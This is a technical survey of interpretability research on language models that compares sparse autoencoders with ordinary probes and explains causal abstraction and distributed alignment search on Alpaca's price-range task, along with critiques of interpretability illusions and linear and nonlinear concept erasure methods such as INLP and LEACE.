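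Such a list would also depend on context. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original latents should all remain active, but in their SAEs for a small Gemma 3 model, some switched off. One possible reason is absorption, with a more specific latent replacing the general one, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

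### Assigning a latent to each concept

Yang and colleagues' own method, AlignSAE, avoids the search by deciding in advance which latent should represent each concept. They first train an SAE in the usual way, with 10,000 latents plus six reserved for the six relations. A second phase uses labels and adds three terms to the loss. The first penalises the SAE unless the right reserved latent is the most active. The second penalises correlation between the reserved latents and the rest, so that the rest don't also represent the concept. The third penalises errors when a small additional network predicts the answer to the question from the reserved latents alone.

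In GPT-2's layer 6, the right latent was the most active one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with new wording. The effective number of latents fell to about 1. The comparison with an ordinary SAE favors the method, because the paper's formula counts only the six reserved latents, so the number could never exceed six, while an ordinary SAE's could reach the thousands.

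Changing the model's answers provides better evidence. When the researchers added twice the decoder weights of another relation's latent to the stream, the model gave the right answer for that other relation about 85% of the time. For example, it named a person's university when asked for their date of birth. Adding ten times the decoder weights reduced the success rate to 23%.

AlignSAE's drawback is that somebody has to list and label the concepts first, and those labels can also be used to train an ordinary probe. On a harder task with 20 relations, such a probe identified the relation almost perfectly, although AlignSAE was better at changing the answer. The researchers note that the match between latents and concepts comes from their training method and need not reflect how the model organises the concepts. Their main experiments used only GPT-2 and artificial data.

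### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If SAE latents match the model's concepts better than raw activations do, a probe that uses latents should need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

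For each task, the researchers ranked latents by the same difference in averages that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons, and trained probes on the top 16 or 128. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied directly to the stream, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, because choosing on the test data would have favoured whichever group had more methods. They made this choice once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on the test data.

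With plenty of training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting in tests of scarce or poor data. For these tests, the researchers varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random.

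They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It fired less strongly in all 15 other languages tested than in English.

An earlier comparison by Anthropic researchers had slightly favoured SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this by letting the SAE probes use latents from every token while the ordinary probes were limited to the last one. SAE probes then won on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use every token, with learned weights for each, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

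The 113 tasks have since become part of what Goodfire calls the field's standard evaluation of SAEs, but they test SAEs only indirectly. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might help a probe only slightly, because logistic regression can already find a good direction if the concept has one.

SAE latents don't reduce the computation needed to read a concept either. Each latent takes as many multiplications as an ordinary probe, so a probe that uses 128 latents takes about 128 times as many. On Gemma 2 2B, computing a whole dictionary of 16,384 latents takes about 38 million multiplications per token. An SAE can only save work in finding concepts, and that depends on whether its latents correspond to something real in the model.

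### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can describe its latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first examined what good reconstruction shows. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each, every one the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Some directions were common and others very rare, as concepts probably are in real text.

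An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong. All four SAE designs in the test reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK design recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK found almost all of the 3,200 directions, but one of the other designs still found only 3.

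Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose parts they had fixed at random values. If learning the latents matters, the random versions should do much worse. The results below are for one SAE design with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Editing" is a test like the one that makes the model place Paris in Japan. Guessing would give a probe accuracy of 0.5.

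| Version | Variation explained | Accuracy, one latent | Accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Training the SAEs clearly helps, though by less than many of their users would expect. The headline finding that random versions match the trained one nearly holds on some measures, but no single random version comes close on all of them, because the closest version differs between measures. Over three layers or models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With a single latent in layer 19, the best random version trailed by 0.05 to 0.08.

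The second row is also not fully random, because training could move each latent's decoder weights as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting direction. Such weights can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction at right angles to the start. Latent 6510, the main latent for words beginning with S in a fully trained SAE, has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, so the restriction allows about as much alignment as that latent has.

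The random encoder is the most relevant comparison for someone who wants to read concepts, because the encoder determines the direction each latent reads. A single latent that reads a random direction classified concepts with 64% accuracy. With more than 70,000 random directions, almost any concept will correlate with some of them, just as random sets of Pythia neurons did surprisingly well.

Tests of the latents' descriptions are also easy to pass. In a test like the one on Qwen neurons, with random text as the easy contrast, a judge model's accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the version whose decoder stayed near its starting values. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

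### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if their random starting weights differ. A list of latents for "begins with S" from one run may therefore have no close counterpart in another. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this difference to the encoder, which has to estimate all the latents in a single step. If the estimates are poor, training adjusts the decoder to fit them.

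Their method has no encoder. For each token, it searches for the latents a, none of them negative, that minimise

½ × (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of a)

where x̂ is the reconstruction from those latents. The penalty makes the active latents too small, so the method then adjusts their sizes without it, and only after that updates the dictionary. It also penalises pairs of very similar latents that are active on the same token.

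On artificial data with known directions, the method recovered nearly all of them in 16 settings, including large dictionaries with many rare directions, where ordinary SAEs did badly. On activations from two language models and two vision models, the method's dictionaries agreed across runs 17.6% better than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its latents' activations agreed 35.9% better.

Each reading now takes more computation, because the search runs for many steps on every token. This is the trade-off between layer width and computation that Shi and colleagues described. Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is right. In the artificial data, agreement accompanied recovery of the true directions, but the concepts in that data occurred independently, which real concepts often don't. An absorbed dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty than a clean one, so a method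 that searches more thoroughly under the same penalty might well arrive at the same absorbed dictionary every time.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers can replace the real stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model performs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, running GPT-4 on this SAE's reconstructions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

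Papers often report the share of the loss recovered, which makes the SAE look better. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers set the whole stream to zero, and is 2.5 with the reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token 39% less probability, which is a large drop for a capable model.

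A monitor can compute the latents while the model runs on its real activations, so it doesn't need to replace them with the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues similarly added the reconstruction error back in their experiments so that the SAE would not change the model's answers. The lost performance still matters for reading because it shows that the reconstruction leaves out things the model uses. These could include a concept that an ordinary probe can still find, since it reads the residual stream itself.

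### Concepts that nobody thought to label

The strongest case for SAEs is that they don't require anyone to name a concept first. A probe for deception can detect only what its labels describe, but a dictionary might contain a latent for something no one had thought to look for. Choi and colleagues list uses of this kind, such as searching for hidden biases in models and datasets and suggesting factors to study in scientific and medical data.

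Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in a widely used grammar dataset, yet it often fired on sentences labelled as grammatical. Many of these turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, perhaps because a classifier that uses only one number has little capacity to fit bad labels.

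Another latent separated human from AI-written text fairly well in one dataset, but it fired mainly on punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI-written passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe trained on the dataset could have appeared to recognise AI writing by learning this difference.

In both cases, the researchers later found they could have reached the same conclusion by reading the text that an ordinary probe scored highest. That weakens the claim that SAEs were necessary. But an ordinary probe gives one combined direction per task, and the researchers acknowledge that separate latents can show several reasons why two groups of text differ. Tools for browsing latents and their descriptions also exist. It may therefore make sense to use an SAE to suggest concepts and an ordinary probe to read them, though the probe still needs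 labeled examples.

Finding a concept in a dictionary also depends on accurate descriptions of the latents. One latent identified text about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it. OpenAI reports that many latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were hard to interpret because their activations had no clear pattern or were unrelated to their apparent concept. The rarest concepts may have no latent unless the dictionary is very large, and a concept that lies along a curve instead of a single direction may be split among several latents.

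## A price range in Alpaca: testing a concept by causal abstraction

A probe or an SAE latent can track a concept that the model never uses. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that could solve the task, with the concept as one of its intermediate values. Part of the network counts as representing the concept only if swapping that part's value between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Ablating a circuit can show that a model gets worse at choosing a verb, but this test requires the model to give a particular new answer.

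*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher chooses the algorithm first and then looks for it in the network. The approach therefore can't reveal a concept that nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE might.

### One swap by hand

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test on a language model in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should answer "Yes" if the amount lies in the range and "No" otherwise. Alpaca is right about 85% of the time.

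One algorithm for this task makes two checks, whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "Yes" if both hold. Take a base input with a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and a source input with a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. Now give the base the source's result for the lower bound:

| | Above lower bound | Below upper bound | Answer |
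|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no | yes | No |
| Source | yes | no | No |
| Base with the source's lower check | yes | yes | Yes |

To do the same in the network, we run the source and record the activations that we think hold the lower check. We then run the base with those activations in place of its own. This swap is called an interchange intervention. It succeeds if the model now answers "Yes". The model can't have copied that answer from the source, because the source's answer was "No".

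Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If 860 of 1,000 swaps match, the IIA is 0.86.

Swaps can also distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers on ordinary inputs. For example, a model could find the midpoint of the range and check whether the amount is within half the range's width of it. If the base's midpoint is replaced with the source's, 6.00, the amount of 1.50 is 4.50 away, which is more than half the width (2.50). This algorithm therefore predicts "No" where the other predicts "Yes".

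### Learning which directions to swap

Swapping individual neurons fails if a concept lies along a direction that doesn't line up with a single neuron. In the rotated pair from the opening section, neuron 1 is 0.71a − 0.71b and neuron 2 is 0.71a + 0.71b. Suppose the base contains only concept B (a = 0, b = 1) and the source contains only concept A (a = 1, b = 0). We want to copy A's value and leave B alone, which should give a = 1 and b = 1. Copying neuron 1 sets a to 1 but also sets b to 0. Copying neuron 2 changes nothing, and copying both turns the base into the source. No choice of neurons works, but if we first rotate the space back by 45 degrees, the coordinates become a and b, and we can copy a by itself.

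Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Write h for the residual stream at one token and R for the matrix that rotates it:

z = R × h

new z = the first k entries of the source's z, then the remaining entries of the base's z

new h = Rᵀ × new z

Rᵀ, the transpose of R, undoes the rotation. The model continues its computation from the new h, and training adjusts R to make the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions. The model's weights stay fixed. Alpaca's stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so R has 16.8 million entries.

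*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and found perfect alignments in small models for two relations, equality and entailment between words. The subspace for entailment consisted of smaller parts that represented the identities of the words, so even a perfect alignment doesn't show that a concept is a single unit in the network.

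In this original version, the researcher has to choose k and train again for each value. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns k along with the rotation by making the boundary soft. If the boundary is at b, coordinate i takes roughly this share of its value from the source, and the rest from the base:

share(i) = 1 / (1 + e^((i − b)/β))

With b = 300 and β = 50, coordinate 200 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 400 takes 12%. Because the shares change smoothly with b, training can move the boundary gradually. Training also lowers β from 50 to 0.1, which makes the boundary almost sharp. The final test uses a hard cut-off.

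### Two boundary checks in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers (every fifth layer from 0 to 30). At each of these layers, they tried every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm over all layers, tokens and three training runs, along with the approximate IIA of a random rotation.

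| Algorithm | What is swapped | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Each of the two checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | Both bounds as one value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms with boundary checks had IIAs close to Alpaca's own 85% accuracy on the task, and the other two were not far above their baselines. An IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes.

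The checks were complete by about layer 10, at a token just after the amount, where the IIA for both boundaries was 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. IIA was much lower at the next four tokens and high again at the last token in later layers, which suggests that the model copies the results to the position where it answers.

In successful runs, each check took up 5–10% of the stream, or about 200 to 400 rotated coordinates. That is a lot for a yes-or-no value, which could fit in one number, but training settled on this size and it has not been shown to be the minimum. A swap also has to replace everything that later layers use, whereas reading the result of the check might take only a single direction. Computing 300 rotated coordinates takes about 1.2 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary probe.

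One can also find a check outside the block at layer 10. Stanford NLP's tutorial on this experiment, *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, points out that several places in Alpaca give good alignments for the same variable, and asks which of them would determine the model's output if their values conflicted.

The rotations worked well on prompts that differed from their training data. A rotation that Wu and colleagues trained only on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant sentences before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the IIA for both boundaries only to 0.83. The IIA was 0.71 on questions that Alpaca gets wrong, so the model may be making the same checks on these questions and narrowly missing the right answer.

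An average IIA doesn't show which inputs an algorithm fails on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C". One place in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. They then looked for groups of inputs in which nearly every pair could be swapped successfully in both directions. The largest group consisted mostly of inputs for which "A and B" was false. For these inputs the answer is C, so a place that holds only C passes the test on them. The 14% of swaps that failed in Alpaca could likewise come mostly from one kind of input, or they could be scattered across many kinds.

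Finding and verifying the two boundary checks took far more work than reading them. Each alignment used 20,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on a high-end graphics processor. The whole study ran for about two weeks on 16 such processors, or roughly 5,400 processor-hours.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the price test on a larger model, though Stanford NLP's public tutorial, *Boundless DAS*, shows how to reproduce the lower-boundary result on Alpaca. Wu and colleagues expected the method to work on Bloom, a model with 176 billion weights. The rotation for one token would have 205 million entries, about 12 times as many as for Alpaca, while Bloom has about 25 times as many weights. Aligning ten tokens at once would be much harder, because even in Alpaca the rotation would have about 1.7 billion entries, too many to train on one of the processors Wu and colleagues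 used.

### Swaps that use a dormant route

DAS accepts any rotation that produces the right answers, even if the model doesn't normally compute them that way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

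Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is connected to the output but is zero for every input. If we swap from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, we add 2 to each of them, because the source is higher by 4 on unit 1 and equal on unit 2. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the swap didn't change unit 3.

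MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to". To complete them, the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this position in an MLP block's neurons and another in the residual stream, then measured how far swapping activations along each direction pushed the model towards the wrong name. If the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by more than 100%, the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

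| What is swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the block has a large effect, which is suspicious because swapping the whole block has almost none. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output also eliminates most of that effect. The direction in the stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues think a similar dormant route could explain why editing a fact often works in layers that don't seem to store it.

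Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part is a poor test. In the network with three units, they apply it to unit 3, which plainly carries the signal. The trimmed swap moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas the full swap moves it to 5. By the same arithmetic, the dormant route reaches 2.6, more than the real one. If we instead rescale each trimmed direction to length one, both routes reach 5. Either way, the test fails to distinguish the real route from the dormant one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two routes. They argue that this isn't true of GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different parts of the model.

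The reply also treats the direction in GPT-2's neurons as a failure to find anything, since it changed only 4% of answers. It warns that the logit difference can halve without changing what the model does, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning, but the example is extreme. The logit difference in these sentences averages about 3.5, so the swap typically cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Several such components together could change the answer.

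The dispute is less of a concern for Alpaca because Wu and colleagues swapped parts of the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely, and because the rotations carried over to new prompts.

### From gender to verb number

In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues described a broader version of the problem, in which neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. They chose a deliberately absurd algorithm for the billion-weight Pythia model: a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". The model has learned English grammar and doesn't follow this rule, yet they found a map under which swapping the gender of a singular subject reliably switched the verb between singular and plural.

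A simplified version with two numbers shows how this is possible. Let the first number be the subject's gender, −1 for male and 1 for female, and the second its grammatical number, negative for singular and positive for plural. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). With a rotation, a swap between them reads and writes along the same direction. The direction that moves "the man" furthest toward plural lies halfway between the two axes, and it moves "the man" only to (0, 0), the border of plural. A linear map that can also stretch the space can read along one direction and write along another. For example, it can read gender alone and, for each unit of difference in gender, add 1 to gender and 2 to grammatical number. The two subjects differ in gender by 2, so "the man" moves to (1, 3), which is clearly plural.

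The maps in the experiment were only slightly more flexible than rotations, since they rotated the whole stream and then applied a linear map to two of its coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but were much less reliable. Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations can produce such false matches, though only under stricter conditions.

Researchers are unlikely to believe that a model runs an absurd algorithm, so a second test used one they had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it may compute a separate yes-or-no value for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Although rotations had failed to find the carry, the slightly more flexible map found it with high accuracy. But removing both of the map's coordinates from the stream lowered the model's accuracy on addition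 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model might have compensated for the loss, but it more likely doesn't use this subspace to carry.

They also moved inputs to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the two false cases, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. This check needs no labels beyond those for the original test, and it could expose some false matches with a high IIA.

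### When any network fits any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes a few further assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable:

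- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs leave a layer in exactly the same state.
- Every answer is reachable from some state of each layer.
- The steps of the algorithm can be placed in the order of the network's layers.

A complicated enough map can itself perform the computation we were hoping to find in the network. Since each state identifies its input, the map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable from it. After a swap, it can output a state that leads to the required answer.

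Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible networks as maps for Pythia models on the task with two names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models, which can't do the task. For the model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task.

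These maps failed on names outside their training data, so testing them on new inputs would have exposed them. Wu and colleagues had seen the same failure with rotations. On an untrained LLaMA, the best IIA was 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always predicting the more common answer, and it fell to 0 in every transfer test. They could even train a swap that made this model output "dog" and "give" instead of "Yes" and "No". They warned that very large models might be more prone to such accidental matches.

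Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained language model using a variable that it represents non-linearly, although some variables take up several dimensions. But researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find such a variable. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear representations. The parasite features also show that even a linear map can be too flexible.

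### The count depends on the translator

The number of dimensions that a concept needs is therefore defined only once we say which translators between activations and concepts are allowed. The same concept can go from impossible to find to fitting in a single coordinate without any change to the network:

| Permitted translator | Concept A in the rotated pair | The carry in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
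| A choice of neurons | No choice works | Not tested here |
| A rotation | One coordinate | No good match |
| A rotation, then a linear map of two coordinates | One coordinate | One coordinate, probably a false match |

With unrestricted maps, a match is guaranteed for any task the network can solve, so finding one is no evidence of how the network solves the task. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even when a network and an algorithm agree perfectly under swaps, we may still not know where in the network each variable is. To know that, we also have to specify which block of activations belongs to which variable.

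Detection also depends on the translator, since a reader with a ReLU can separate two rare concepts that share one number far better than a linear reader can. At worst, a more flexible reader can find information that the model doesn't use, but a more flexible map for swaps can make the model behave as if it had a concept it lacks.

A boundary check in Alpaca thus takes up 200 to 400 dimensions of the residual stream at one token, when measured using rotations. A more flexible map might well need fewer dimensions, but that could be because the map does some of the computation itself rather than because Alpaca represents the check compactly.

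## Gender and days of the week: how many directions carry a concept

If we allow only linear readers, the number of directions a concept takes up depends on whether we want to read the concept or remove it. We can read it from one good copy of the information, but to remove it so that no linear reader can find it, we have to deal with every copy, which could take many more directions.

The linear representation hypothesis suggests that both numbers should be small. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a model represents every concept along a single direction, and the second is that each activation is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The triangle of French, Python and patents satisfies both. Gender and the day of the week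 have been important in testing the hypothesis. Gender at first seemed to take up hundreds of directions, while the day of the week seems to take up two.

### Removing gender one classifier at a time

Much of the work on gender uses about 393,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and profession (one of 28). A classifier trained to predict the profession also picks up gender. In professions with many women, for example, it tends to recognise women more reliably than men. To prevent this, researchers try to remove gender from the activations before the classifier uses them, a method called concept erasure.

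Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's direction. If w is that direction, with length one, then

new x = x − (w · x) × w

The method then trains another classifier on what is left and removes its direction too, repeating until no classifier does better than guessing. Each round removes one direction, so the number of rounds seems to equal the number of directions that carry gender.

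For the biographies, the researchers ran 300 rounds on BERT activations, which have 768 numbers each. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

A second experiment shows more clearly that removing a concept can take more directions than reading it. It used GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, and labelled words as male or female by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". That one direction was therefore enough to read the labels. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier still had an accuracy of 54.4%, and 35 rounds brought it down to 49.3%. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%.

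### Why one direction is enough

Most of those rounds were unnecessary. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, and that otherwise some linear classifier can.

This is because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so its average score on women's biographies equals its score on their average activation. If men's biographies have the same average activation, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss, and the classifier would do at least as well by giving every biography the same score. If the average activations differ, putting a small weight on the difference beats a constant guess.

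Two averages differ along only one direction, so removing that direction is enough for a two-way concept. A concept with k classes takes at most k − 1. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this while changing the activations as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that separates the classes, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a two-way concept, the formula simplifies to

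new x = x − d × (g · (x − μ)) / (g · d)

g = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the numbers vary together. LEACE therefore reads the concept along g and removes it along d, and these directions usually differ.

A four-point example from Belrose and colleagues can be adapted to biographies, with each biography represented by two numbers. The first number is 1 for a long biography and −1 for a short one. The second is the first plus 1 for a woman, or the first minus 1 for a man. All four combinations of length and gender are equally common. Subtracting the first number from the second recovers gender perfectly, so the best direction for reading it is (−1, 1). But the class averages are (0, 1) for women and (0, −1) for men, so the direction to remove is (0, 1).

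| Biography | Original | After one round of INLP | Second number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, long | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man, long | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, short | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, short | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

INLP removes the reading direction, (−1, 1). The class averages still differ afterwards, and a cut-off of 1 on either number classifies three of the four biographies correctly. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, which also holds the information about the biography's length.

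Setting the second number to zero removes gender and keeps length, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE does the same with a change of 1. In the formula, d = (0, 2), g = (−2, 2) and g · d = 4. For the woman with a long biography, g · x = 2, so LEACE subtracts half of d and moves her point from (1, 2) to (1, 1). In effect, it replaces the second number with the best guess of it from the first.

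On the real biographies, LEACE removed one direction from BERT's activations and reduced a linear gender classifier to guessing, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gender classifier still did better than guessing after INLP removed 100 directions. For parts of speech, which have 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 directions, while classifiers still did better than guessing after 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that removing one direction from word vectors like GloVe's hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The hundreds of rounds therefore mostly reflected how INLP chooses directions, and were a poor measure of how widely gender is spread through the model.

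The comparison between 1 and 300 is still somewhat unfair, because Ravfogel and colleagues had a stricter goal. In each round, they trained the classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would also be hard to read within a single profession, such as among nurses. LEACE equalises the averages only over the whole dataset, which probably explains why some bias came back when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations. Erasure had cut the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining raised it to 0.158. By the same argument about averages, removing only 29 directions, one for each of the 28 professions and one for the whole dataset, would meet both standards.

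The guarantee is also limited to loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal averages can still differ in how a linear score ranks them. Suppose three women score 1 and one scores −3, while three men score −1 and one scores 3. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at zero classifies six of the eight people correctly, and the AUC is 0.56.

### What a linear eraser leaves behind

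A nonlinear reader may still recover a concept after LEACE has removed it. If half the women had a reading of 1, the other half −1, and all the men 0, the averages would be equal, but squaring the reading would separate the groups perfectly. Similarly, after 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

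We have no comparable count of directions for nonlinear readers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. Recovering the concept became steadily harder as that number fell, and no single direction accounted for the change. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, instead train a network to compress each activation into a code that is statistically independent of gender. A second network rebuilds the activation from the code and the gender label, so the code must keep everything except gender. Nonlinear readers then did little better than guessing on the biographies. The method's guarantee holds only if the rebuilding and the independence are both perfect, which training doesn't ensure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear reader, because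 a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

This matters inside a language model because its later layers can also read information nonlinearly. An MLP block could compute gender from what is left after erasure and write it back into the residual stream along a new direction. Attention could also copy gender from another token. In the BERT experiment, LEACE changed only the final activation at one special token, leaving the activations at words such as "she" unchanged.

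To remove a concept throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer in order. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, pass the altered activations to the next layer, and repeat. Fitting every layer on the original model could fail because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. The number of directions erased grows with the number of layers, even though a linear probe may need only one of them to recover the concept.

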